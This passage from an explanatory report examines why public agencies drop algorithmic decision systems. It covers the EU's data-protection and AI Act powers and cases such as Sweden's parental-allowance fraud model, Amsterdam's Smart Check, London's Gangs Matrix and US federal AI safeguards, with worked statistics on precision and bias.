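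Many criticised systems also survive. Johnson and colleagues describe owners who ignored their critics or tried to discredit them. One of their cases is Takaful, an algorithm that allocates cash payments to poor families in Jordan, which was still in use when they wrote. Some other owners gave up an algorithm within hours of learning of the harm. Johnson and colleagues list public awareness of the algorithm and the visibility of criticism among the factors that influenced whether, and how quickly, an organisation abandoned it.

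The political damage from keeping a system seems to matter more than the system's visibility. MyCity stayed online even though anyone could test it. English ministers faced hundreds of thousands of angry families with a deadline days away, whereas Adams faced some embarrassing articles and few identifiable victims. People on benefits are often in the weakest position because their cases come up one at a time, many have reason to fear attention, and politicians can win votes by being strict with them. Reporters can make up for some of this by gathering cases, as they did before Sweden's agency stopped using its fraud model, but they can't give politicians an electoral reason to act.

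### Could publicity end a useful system?

Publicity is also a poor test of whether a system does more good than harm. Reporters find a system's errors much more easily than its successes. They can interview a pupil who lost a university place, but nobody can identify the child who was safe because a risk score prompted a visit. Reporters seldom have figures for the errors people would make without the system. Under enough pressure, a minister might drop a tool that made better decisions than the staff who replaced it.

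Replacing the A-level algorithm's grades with teachers' grades was fairer to many individuals, but it raised the share of A and A* grades in England from about 25 percent in 2019 to about 38 percent. Popular courses had more qualified applicants than places, so universities had to expand or ask students to wait a year. Teachers can also be biased, and some had graded more generously than others, so pupils with strict teachers were now at a disadvantage.

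Even so, ending it was the right decision. The algorithm matched the national pattern by giving pupils grades that their own work could not change, which was a bad way to decide who went to university. Ofqual controlled grade inflation, but that did not help pupils who received the wrong grade.

The objection is stronger in Oregon. Human screeners can also produce racial disparities, and dropping a score does not remove those disparities. To know whether families were better off, the state would have had to compare decisions made with the tool, without it and under the new process. The department referred to an analysis but would not elaborate on the disparities behind its decision, so outsiders could not tell whether the pressure had helped remove a harmful tool or a useful one.

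Britain's bank checks could present the same difficulty. In October 2026, the MP Andrew Snowden asked the DWP how it had calculated projected savings of £1.2 billion over five years. The department referred him to an impact assessment and said it could not divide the savings between preventing fraud and correcting mistakes by claimants or officials, according to UK Parliament. Without that breakdown, or the number of people the tests have wrongly flagged, neither campaigners nor ministers can show whether the checks are worth keeping.

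## What can data-protection authorities and other regulators stop?

Unlike campaigners and members of parliament, a data-protection authority can require an agency to say how well a system works. In the European Union, it can also ban the agency from using personal data in the system, without waiting for a lawsuit or an election.

### Data-protection law

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 25 May 2018. Under Article 58, a data-protection authority can demand information, issue a reprimand, order an organisation to change how it handles data or to erase it, or impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". It can also fine public bodies where national law allows. Processing means nearly anything an organisation does with personal data, including storing it, so a ban can stop any system that scores people,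 but not a program that predicts burglaries by neighbourhood from data that identify nobody.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for governments, because a parliament can pass the law an agency needs.

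Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Most government systems leave the final decision to an official, so disputes tend to be about what "solely" means. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. An agency therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having someone approve whatever the computer recommends.

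These rules may change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, and member states were still negotiating them in April 2026 (Council of the EU, *Presidency revised compromise text of the Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems whether or not they use personal data. It bans some practices and sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the high-risk duties because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. After those changes, made by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules most relevant to withdrawal apply from these dates:

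| Rule | What it does | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 58 | Lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data | 25 May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Restricts decisions based solely on automated processing | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Bans practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 5, as extended in 2026 | Bans certain systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
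| AI Act, Article 79 | Lets a national authority order an operator to correct, withdraw or recall a system | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 20 | Requires providers to correct, withdraw, disable or recall high-risk systems that break the rules | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Requires agencies and other users to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights | The same dates as Article 20 |

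If a high-risk system intended for public authorities was already in use before the new duties begin, its provider and users have extra time to comply, until 2 August 2030, unless someone significantly changes its design first.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personal characteristics and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. It also bans predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of them. An ordinary fraud score that draws on a person's benefit claims may well fall outside both bans.

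The withdrawal procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* begins when a national authority has sufficient reason to think that a system puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. If the authority finds that the system breaks the AI Act, it must give the operator at most 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it. If the operator does not, the authority can prohibit the system in its country. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system involves a banned practice.

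This power has been available since August 2026, but regulators must find a breach to use it, and most of the rules that a welfare or policing system might break do not apply yet, so the GDPR will usually be the stronger tool until December 2027. Some countries were also slow to choose their regulators. In Sweden, an inquiry had proposed that IMY regulate some uses of AI, and agencies were still commenting on the proposal in February 2026, according to Försäkringskassan's *Betänkandet Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2026).

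### Sweden's fraud model

Försäkringskassan's model scored parents who claimed temporary parental allowance, which compensates them for staying home with a sick child. It had been in use since at least 2013, according to Amnesty International's *Sweden* (2024). The fraud investigators who handled the highest-scoring cases could look through parents' social media, obtain information from banks and schools, and interview neighbours.

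The agency received early warnings. In 2018 ISF, the inspectorate that oversees it, concluded that the model did not treat people equally. The agency rejected this conclusion and questioned ISF's analysis. According to Amnesty International, the agency's data protection officer warned in 2020 that it had no legal basis for profiling people.

Lighthouse Reports (2024), an investigative newsroom, first asked the agency about its algorithms in October 2021. It sent dozens of requests over the next three years, went to court twice, and received almost nothing. When the reporters asked for figures they knew were in the agency's annual reports, the agency told them the figures were confidential. The breakthrough came when ISF gave them the data behind its 2018 report, which the agency had refused to release. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published their findings on 27 November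 2024.

The data covered 6,129 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017, as Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* explains. The agency had picked 1,047 of them at random, and the model had picked the other 5,082. The random cases showed how often each group made mistakes in their claims. The model's cases showed whom it selected and how often it was right. The reporters then estimated what these results implied for all 977,730 applicants:

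| Comparison | Chance of selection | Chance of a false positive for someone who made no mistake | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 0.93 times |
| Foreign background, compared with Swedish background | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times |
| No degree, compared with a degree | 3.3 times | Over 3 times | 1.19 times |
| Income below the median, compared with above | 3.0 times | Over 3 times | 1.09 times |

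The last two columns can support opposite conclusions about whether a model is fair, and people who disagree about its fairness are often relying on different ones. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 parents in one group have made mistakes, and 100 of 1,000 in another. A model flags 100 parents in the first group and 50 in the second. Half of those flagged in each group have made mistakes, so the model's precision is equal. But it has wrongly flagged 50 of the 800 parents in the first group who made no mistakes (6.3 percent), and 25 of the 900 in the second (2.8 percent).

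The evidence of unfairness is therefore strongest for women. They made no more mistakes than men in the random sample, yet the model flagged them more often and its flags were correct less often. For the other three groups, the agency could have replied that the model's flags were correct more often than for everyone else. Even so, all four groups made up a larger share of the people flagged than of the people with mistakes in the random sample, so the model magnified any real differences.

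The analysis used data that were seven years old by publication. The reporters never saw the model, so they could not tell what had caused the differences. "Mistakes" included both honest errors and fraud, because the investigators' results did not separate the two.

Försäkringskassan did not dispute the analysis. It argued that its models were more accurate than random selection, and that selection did not disadvantage anyone, since a human investigator always made the final decision. The second argument is weak because an investigation could delay payments a family needed. The Hague court had also treated SyRI's risk reports as serious in themselves.

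The agency had its own fairness test, which it introduced after ISF's criticism. A group failed the first step only if its share of the model's selections was double or half its share of the random sample, or differed from it by more than 30 percentage points. If a group failed, the agency then checked how accurate the model was for that group. When the reporters applied the test to the 2017 data, the model passed. They calculated that the first step would have let a model select nearly four times as many women as men.

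### How the Swedish case ended

The story alone did not end the system. In February 2025 the minister responsible, Anna Tenje, told parliament that officials always checked flagged cases by hand and that the law now explicitly allowed the agency to use personal data in its checks. She assumed the agency was applying the law correctly, according to Socialdepartementet's *Svar på fråga 2024/25:728 av Isabell Mixter (V) Försäkringskassans användning av AI* (2025).

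IMY opened its case on 19 June 2025, nearly seven months after the story, which it cited as one reason. In *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY asked how the selection worked, whose data it used, and whether the agency had assessed the risks to people's privacy. It set a deadline of 22 August and warned that it could respond to any failings with a reprimand, an order or a fine.

On 5 September, the agency told IMY that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY closed the case on 18 November.

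These dates suggest that the inquiry was the trigger. The agency must have stopped using the model around the end of July or the start of August, about six weeks after IMY's letter and shortly before the deadline. Its stated reason, that it wanted to check the model against the AI Act, explains the timing less well. The high-risk duties were then still a year away, and public authorities already had until 2030 to bring older systems into compliance. The ban on social scoring did apply, so a legal check was sensible, but the agency had known about the ban for a year.

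The agency also told Computer Weekly that employers now sent it data on absences, which it expected to be fairly accurate. This data probably made the model easier to give up.

IMY's inquiry covered only temporary parental allowance, and the model was one of several that the agency used. No one has decided whether the agency may use similar models for other benefits. The question is likely to come up again, because a government inquiry has since proposed that the agency develop its use of data. Sweden's human rights institute, Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter, welcomed the proposal but warned of poor transparency and discriminatory results (*Remissvar över betänkandet Ett datalyft mot fel, fusk och frånvaro (SOU 2025:108)*).

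### Austria's ban on scoring job-seekers

Austria's data-protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, acted much more forcefully, but a court eventually ruled that it was wrong. The country's employment service, AMS, had been developing a statistical model since 2016 to estimate each unemployed person's chances of finding work. Advisers would have had to use it from 1 January 2021, according to *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023), a judgment by the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, the country's highest administrative court. The model sorted people into groups with high, medium and low chances, and AMS planned to give the most support to the middle group.

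In August 2020 Austria's data-protection authority banned the public employment service, AMS, from using its system for scoring jobseekers, before the system's national launch. The authority found that AMS had no adequate legal basis for processing the data and that the scores were prohibited automated decisions. AMS replied that its advisers would still decide what help each person received.

A federal court ruled for AMS in December 2020, but the Datenschutzbehörde appealed, and in December 2023 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the ruling and sent the case back. On 1 September 2025 the federal court ruled for AMS again because advisers could override the score and take other information into account, as Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) explains.

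This reasoning depends on what advisers would have done, which no one could observe because the system never launched. A busy adviser might have followed the score almost every time. But a regulator that bans a system before launch also has to predict how officials will behave.

AMS won in court too late to save the project. The ban had covered storing the data as well as using them, so AMS deleted almost everything in the autumn of 2020 and lost work worth about €2.5 million, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. AMS's head, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the project because too much time had passed. Eurofound describes the ruling as supporting the tool's continued use, but by then the tool could no longer be used.

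A temporary limit would have been better than the ban. It could have kept the scores away from job-seekers while preserving the model and its records for the courts. AMS won its first ruling only four months after the ban.

### London's Gangs Matrix

In London, the regulator chose to have the Gangs Matrix fixed rather than withdrawn, and the system lasted another five years. The Matrix was a database in which the Metropolitan Police scored suspected gang members on evidence of violence, weapons offences and police intelligence, then rated them red, amber or green. The police began using it in 2012 and shared its information with bodies such as councils and housing services.

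The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection authority, began investigating in October 2017 after Amnesty International raised concerns. According to Local Government Lawyer, the ICO found that the database had a valid purpose but that officers used it inconsistently and broke data-protection rules. The Independent reports that in November 2018 the ICO issued an enforcement notice that gave the police six months to reform but did not order them to stop collecting the information.

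BBC News' *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix* reported that the police removed 374 people from the database but kept using it, saying that it "saved lives". Their evidence was an analysis of 7,000 people, whose recorded offences had risen before they were added to the Matrix and fallen afterwards. This is weak evidence because the police tend to add people when their offending is at its worst, and it would often have fallen anyway. The Mayor of London's *Review of the MPS Gangs Violence Matrix* also considered the Matrix necessary, but found that the share of young Black men on it was out of proportion to their likelihood of committing crimes or becoming victims.

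A lawsuit led to changes that the notice had not. The civil liberties group Liberty sued in February 2022 on behalf of the musician Awate Suleiman and the organisation UNJUST UK. That November, shortly before the hearing, the Metropolitan Police agreed to redesign the Gangs Matrix completely and removed more than 1,100 people from it, according to Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix*. They also conceded that the Matrix was unlawful, according to Liberty's *Harms of Gangs Matrix set to be repeated, groups warn* (2024). The police stopped using it on 13 February 2024.

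The police replaced the old tool with the Violence Harm Assessment, which scores people on their offences, and they do not share its information with other agencies. But in May 2024, 67 percent of the people on it were Black, according to Ffrench and Whitfield. Katrina Ffrench founded UNJUST UK, so she is not a neutral observer, but the figure comes from the police.

### Clearview's exit from Canada

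Clearview AI sold police a facial recognition service that relied on photographs it had collected from the internet. In February 2020, the privacy authorities of Canada, Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec opened a joint investigation. That July, Clearview told them it would stop offering its service in Canada, and it indefinitely suspended its contract with its last client there, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

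As in Sweden, an open inquiry was enough to end use of the system. But the Canadian authorities kept the case open because of its importance for privacy rights, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Clearview AI ceases offering its facial recognition technology in Canada* (2020). Clearview's exit also did not settle what would happen to the photographs of Canadians in its database.

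The authorities later found that Clearview had broken the law. They recommended that it stay out of Canada, stop collecting images of people there and delete those it already had. Clearview rejected the findings and showed no willingness to follow the other recommendations, according to OIPC Alberta's *Clearview AI’s Unlawful Practices Represented Mass Surveillance of Canadians, Commissioners Say*. In December 2021 the three provincial authorities turned the recommendations into binding orders.

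In June 2021 the federal privacy commissioner also found that the RCMP had broken privacy law by using Clearview's service. If the authorities had closed the file when Clearview left Canada, Canadian police forces would have had much less guidance about buying a similar product from another company.

### Should a regulator close the case?

Inquiries seem to work best when a system is easy to give up. Försäkringskassan had a new source of data, and Clearview had only one client left in Canada, whereas the Metropolitan Police believed they needed the Matrix. This resembles the pattern in the court cases. But four cases are too few to establish it, and inquiries that change nothing are less likely to become well known.

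IMY closed the Swedish case because the system was no longer in use and any risks from it had ceased, according to its lawyer Måns Lysén, as reported by Computer Weekly. IMY had no processing left to ban, and a fine would have moved public money from one part of the state to another. Closing a case early also rewards an agency for stopping. If officials expect a damaging verdict whatever they do, they may keep the system running and defend it in court.

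Regulators also have limited time. The Datenschutzbehörde had the equivalent of 51 full-time staff in 2025 and expected its budget to fall from €6.1 million that year to €5.9 million in 2026, according to Datenschutzbehörde (2025). Datenschutzbehörde (2026) reported a marked rise in complaints. An authority in that position might protect more people by investigating a system that is still running than by spending another year on one that has stopped.

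But closing the case made it harder for the Swedish parents to claim compensation. The GDPR lets people claim it for harm from unlawful processing, and a finding from IMY would have helped the parents prove that the processing was unlawful. Without one, a parent has to prove this from scratch, against an agency that refused for three years to explain its model. Many don't know that an algorithm selected them. As with the Home Office's visa tool, other agencies have no ruling to follow, and an agency with a doubtful system may conclude that it can safely keep using it until a regulator gets in touch.

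IMY should have continued its investigation at least until it decided whether the agency had a legal basis for the profiling. It could have decided this without the model running. The agency's own data protection officer had raised the question five years earlier, and the answer would have applied to the agency's other models.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act add an option between fully investigating a case and simply closing it. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, can end a case by making an operator's promises binding. It must publish the decision, and it can reopen the case if the operator breaks its promises or supplied misleading information. A similar power in Sweden could have let IMY hold Försäkringskassan to a promise to give notice before bringing the model back. The AI Office's power would not have covered that case, because it applies mainly to AI systems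 whose provider also developed the general-purpose model behind them, and to those built into very large online platforms and search engines.

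## When does an agency's own evaluation lead it to stop?

A regulator can demand a system's error rate, but an agency can measure it first. Many agencies that do so find that most of their flags are wrong, often because the event they want to predict is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 benefit claims (1 percent) are fraudulent. A model catches 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 9,900, which is 990 claims. It flags 1,070 claims in total, so its precision is 80 divided by 1,070, or about 7.5 percent. In general:

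precision = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of all cases that are true (the base rate), c is the share of true cases that the model catches, and f is the share of other cases that it wrongly flags. If 10 percent of claims were fraudulent, the same model would have a precision of 47 percent. With fraud at 1 percent, it could wrongly flag no more than about 0.8 percent of honest claims for at least half of its flags to be right.

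This problem doesn't show up in overall accuracy. The model in the example classifies about 90 percent of claims correctly, but a program that flagged no claims would be right 99 percent of the time.

A precision of 7.5 percent can still be useful, since inspectors who picked claims at random would find fraud in only 1 percent of them. That precision may be good enough if a flag leads to a quick look at a file, but not if the flag stops someone's payments. Evaluators therefore have to consider the consequences of a wrong flag and how well staff did without the model.

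### Illinois's child-safety scores

Illinois's Department of Children and Family Services began using the Rapid Safety Feedback program in 2015. After someone reported suspected abuse, two Florida organisations, the nonprofit Eckerd Connects and its for-profit partner Mindshare Technology, scored the children involved from 1 to 100. The score drew on characteristics common in past cases of serious harm, such as the parents' ages, their criminal records and whether a parent had a new boyfriend or girlfriend.

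The program rated more than 4,100 children as having at least a 90 percent chance of being killed or severely injured within two years, according to Capitol Fax's *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (2017). Taken literally, those ratings meant that at least 3,690 of the children would be killed or severely injured. Redden and colleagues report that 369 children under nine had a score of 100 percent. Eckerd later said it regretted language suggesting that it could predict the probability of harm. The scores could at best rank children by risk, but caseworkers had received them as forecasts.

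In December 2017 the department's director, Beverly Walker, ended the $366,000 program because it wasn't "predicting any of the bad cases" (Associated Press, 2017). The alerts had also overwhelmed caseworkers, according to Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017).

Eckerd pointed out in its reply to the Chicago Tribune that the 4,100 cases were less than 3 percent of the more than 150,000 it had analysed. This fairly answers the charge that the program flagged too many children, but it does not show that the program flagged the right ones. If 150 of the 150,000 had been seriously harmed and the program had flagged every one, under 4 percent of its flags would have been correct.

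The state's own records were partly at fault. Redden and colleagues describe data-entry errors in the cases of two children who died while the program was in use, and a case-tracking system that did not link investigations of siblings. After dropping the scores, the department looked for better ways to link investigations, which could help caseworkers with or without a model.

Walker's decision was more a manager's judgement than a formal evaluation, and Redden and colleagues found no sign of an impact assessment or user testing. A few missed deaths are weak evidence against the tool, because even a good score would miss some. But the contract began under her predecessor, so she could end it without defending her own choice.

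Predictive models can be hard to test properly in child welfare. New Zealand planned an observational study of its model for predicting abuse, in which researchers would have scored newborns and waited to see which came to harm. The social development minister, Anne Tolley, stopped the study in 2015 because she objected to treating children as "lab rats". Researchers can instead test a model on old cases, but old records show only the abuse that officials found.

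### Predictive policing in Los Angeles and Baden-Württemberg

The Los Angeles Police Department began using LASER, short for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration, in 2011 to choose places and people for extra attention. Officers gave a person five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a handgun arrest and a violent offence, plus one point for each recent contact with police. Those with the most points went on a list of "chronic offenders". The score was partly circular, because stopping listed people more often raised their scores.

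In March 2019, Mark Smith, the inspector general for the Los Angeles Police Commission, published a review of LASER, a police department program that included a list of "chronic offenders." He found that 44 percent of the people on the list had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had at most one arrest involving a gun. Stations also chose people for the list inconsistently. The department had suspended the list in August 2018, and its chief, Michel Moore, ended the rest of LASER a month after the review came out.

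Smith also examined PredPol, which marks areas about 150 metres across where it predicts crime during a shift. He could not establish whether it reduced crime, partly because the data on officers' time in the marked areas were unreliable. Moore kept PredPol for another year, then ended its use in April 2020, saying the pandemic had left the department without money for it. Campaigners had opposed the software for years, so the budget may not have been the only reason, but citing it let Moore drop PredPol without conceding that they were right.

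Some evidence favoured PredPol. In field trials published in 2015, George Mohler, Martin Short and colleagues compared its predictions with those of crime analysts in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. The algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. In Los Angeles, where the researchers randomly chose which map officers received each day, they estimated that patrols guided by the algorithm cut crime by 7.4 percent. Some of the researchers had a financial interest in the company that made PredPol, so police had good reason to want an independent test. Kent's police stopped using PredPol in 2018, and a senior officer said it predicted locations well but it was hard to show it had reduced crime.

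The German state of Baden-Württemberg tested the burglary-prediction software PRECOBS in and around Stuttgart and Karlsruhe for six months from the end of October 2015, and the trial had an outside evaluator. PRECOBS relies on the finding that burglars often return to the same neighbourhood within days. When a burglary looks like the work of a professional, the software raises an alert for the surrounding area, and police can send extra patrols there.

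Dominik Gerstner of the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg concluded that any reduction in burglaries was probably moderate at best, and that officers were divided about the software's value. The effect was hard to measure because a patrol that scares off a burglar makes a correct alert look false. A stronger trial would have sent patrols only a random half of the alerts and compared burglaries in the two sets of areas.

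Gerstner published his evaluation in 2017, but the state kept PRECOBS until 2019. By then recorded home burglaries in Germany had fallen to about 87,000 a year, from about 167,000 in 2015. With fewer burglaries, the software had less data to work from, and police needed it less. The evaluation's uncertain result had given the state a reason to keep testing, and the drop in crime probably made it easier to stop.

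### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam's evaluation of Smart Check was much more thorough. When someone applied for welfare, a caseworker decided whether the application looked suspicious enough to send to an investigator, who could request bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over this screening, hoping to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of incorrect applications. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

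The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and any earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so that staff could see why an application scored highly. Any application scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator.

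Officials consulted Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its personal data commission, all of which approved the project. But in March 2022 members of the Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, asked the city to stop because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, which made the algorithm "disproportionate". They had already persuaded the city to use fewer characteristics.

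### How the city measured and reduced bias

Leaving out nationality did not make the model neutral, because other characteristics can be correlated with it. To measure the bias, the city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the ones it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first model:

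| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants that the model wrongly flagged. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, and people with non-Western nationalities were nearly twice as likely as those with Western ones. As with the Swedish model, another measure showed the opposite disparity, because a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong.

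Adjusting the model to treat the two groups equally by one measure would have left them unequal by another. Judging from the figures, about 53 percent of the Dutch applicants and 40 percent of the non-Dutch applicants did not need investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 10 percent of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged 19 percent of the Dutch applicants who did not need investigating (10 divided by 53) and 25 percent of the non-Dutch ones (10 divided by 40). The city admitted that its labels were partly subjective, so the 53 and 40 percent figures may themselves reflect how strictly staff had judged each group.

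To reduce the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western nationalities. They did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the training data, so the data provided less basis for treating characteristics common among non-Western applicants as warning signs.

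After this reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had not tried to correct other biases, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

The city also checked its human caseworkers for bias, which few agencies do. The caseworkers tended to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the first model tended to wrongly flag men and people of other nationalities. An agency that tests only its model might blame the software for biases in its existing process, or miss the chance to reduce them.

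### What the live pilot found

The model then screened nearly 1,600 real applications in a 2023 pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register gives April to July. The model sent more people to investigators than the old process had, but was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

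The extra investigations probably occurred because cases that deserved investigation were much more common in the training data than among ordinary applications. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers sent only about 7 percent of ordinary applications to an investigator. Suppose that half of the training cases and 7 percent of real applications deserved investigation, and that the two groups were otherwise similar. In training, a score of 0.56 meant odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. Multiplying by 7/93 gives the odds among real applications, about 0.096 to 1, or a probability of about 9 percent. The city was therefore investigating people whose real chance of a serious error could have been as low as 9 percent.

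Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have solved this by raising the threshold, but found the new bias harder to explain. Some of that bias may have been chance. If, hypothetically, 800 men and 800 women had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 100 men and 122 women, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in nine by chance alone. So 1,600 applications may have been too few to establish whether the model treated men and women differently.

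The pilot was also a weaker comparison than the earlier test. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. If so, the city had to judge the model against caseworkers' earlier results, and any change in who applied could have distorted the comparison.

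### Why Amsterdam stopped

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. But de Koning acknowledged they could not "definitely" say it did not discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the council that it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

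The childcare benefits scandal had made that criticism especially dangerous, so politics mattered as well as the test results. Still, the city had decided beforehand to judge the model on whether it was free of bias and better than caseworkers, and the team knew uncorrected bias would end the project. Stopping was also affordable, because the city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on Deloitte's contract, and caseworkers could resume the screening.

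Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, has pointed out a serious weakness in the decision, which is that the city returned to a process its own analysis had found to be biased. The city promised a report on bias among caseworkers but has postponed it several times. It was right not to expand the model, since the model increased investigations in the pilot for little gain. But it should still correct the bias among its caseworkers, and the tests had already shown where to start.

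The city's entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register could also mislead officials in other cities into concluding that the model worked. The entry lists Smart Check as out of use but still contains the claims made for it before the pilot, including that it treats groups more equally and selects applications better than staff do. Officials last changed the entry in September 2025, nearly two years after the city dropped the model.

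### Prototypes that never became services

Ordinary technical problems can end a project before it causes a scandal. In 2015 Hackney Council in London began testing a system from the company Xantura that used school, health and housing records to identify families who might need help. Each month it gave social workers a list of up to 20 families. Redden and colleagues report that the council dropped the pilot in 2019 because the data were more limited than expected and varied in quality, so the system did not provide "sufficiently useful insights" to justify more money.

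A year earlier, the system's alerts had reportedly led to early help for 400 families, but that figure does not show how many of those families social workers would have found anyway. The council later weighed the benefits against the cost of continuing, so its judgement is more informative.

In January 2025 The Guardian reported that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions had shut down or declined to pursue at least six AI prototypes. They included A-cubed, meant to help job centre staff steer people into work, and Aigent, meant to speed up disability benefit payments. Officials had found it hard to make the systems reliable and to scale them up, and described "frustrations and false starts".

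Only months earlier, the department had described A-cubed and Aigent as successful tests in its annual report. Both accounts could be accurate, because a prototype can work on a few examples and still cost too much, or fail too often, to use across a whole department. The department gave few details about why each project ended, so it is hard to separate poor performance from expense. Development problems were also the most common factor in the abandoned projects that practitioners described to Chappidi and Singh.

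Shutting down a prototype early is usually a sign that testing is working. No claimant depended on A-cubed, and no one had to reverse thousands of decisions. But if a department publicises its successful prototypes and says little about the failed ones, other agencies may pay to repeat the same experiments.

### The US rule for high-impact AI

The US government has tried to make stopping automatic. Memorandum M-25-21, which OMB issued in April 2025, gave agencies a year to put minimum safeguards on high-impact AI or "safely discontinue" it. The safeguards include testing before use, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies must also write an impact assessment that compares the AI's expected benefits with existing processes, and someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment.

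However, the memorandum sets no minimum precision or maximum error rate. An official has to sign off on the remaining risk, so a system that performs poorly could still comply if the agency has documented its problems and considers them tolerable. The rule mainly ends the use of systems that lack paperwork or safeguards.

Agencies can also avoid ending a system. They can decide that the AI is not a principal basis for decisions, which removes the high-impact label. They can run a pilot of limited scale and duration, which is exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Intelligence agencies are fully exempt.

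Government Executive (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses in the agencies' inventories, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline of 3 April 2026. Their answers and updated inventories show few clear terminations:

| Agency | Stopped or moved out of use | Kept, reclassified or exempted |
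|---|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short, but gave no number | Listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| Veterans Affairs | Retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to development | Reported on safeguards for 90 deployed uses |
| NASA | Said it had removed uses that fell short | Kept one high-impact use whose independent review was unfinished |
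| State | Retired one high-impact pilot, though a spokesperson said nothing had been decommissioned | Kept two uses with no information about appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | None reported | Removed the high-impact label from a records system and kept another use that did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | None reported | Removed the label from two uses of Microsoft's Copilot and waived a review for a document-search tool |
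| General Services Administration | Said it had not had to terminate anything | Did not sort its uses by risk |

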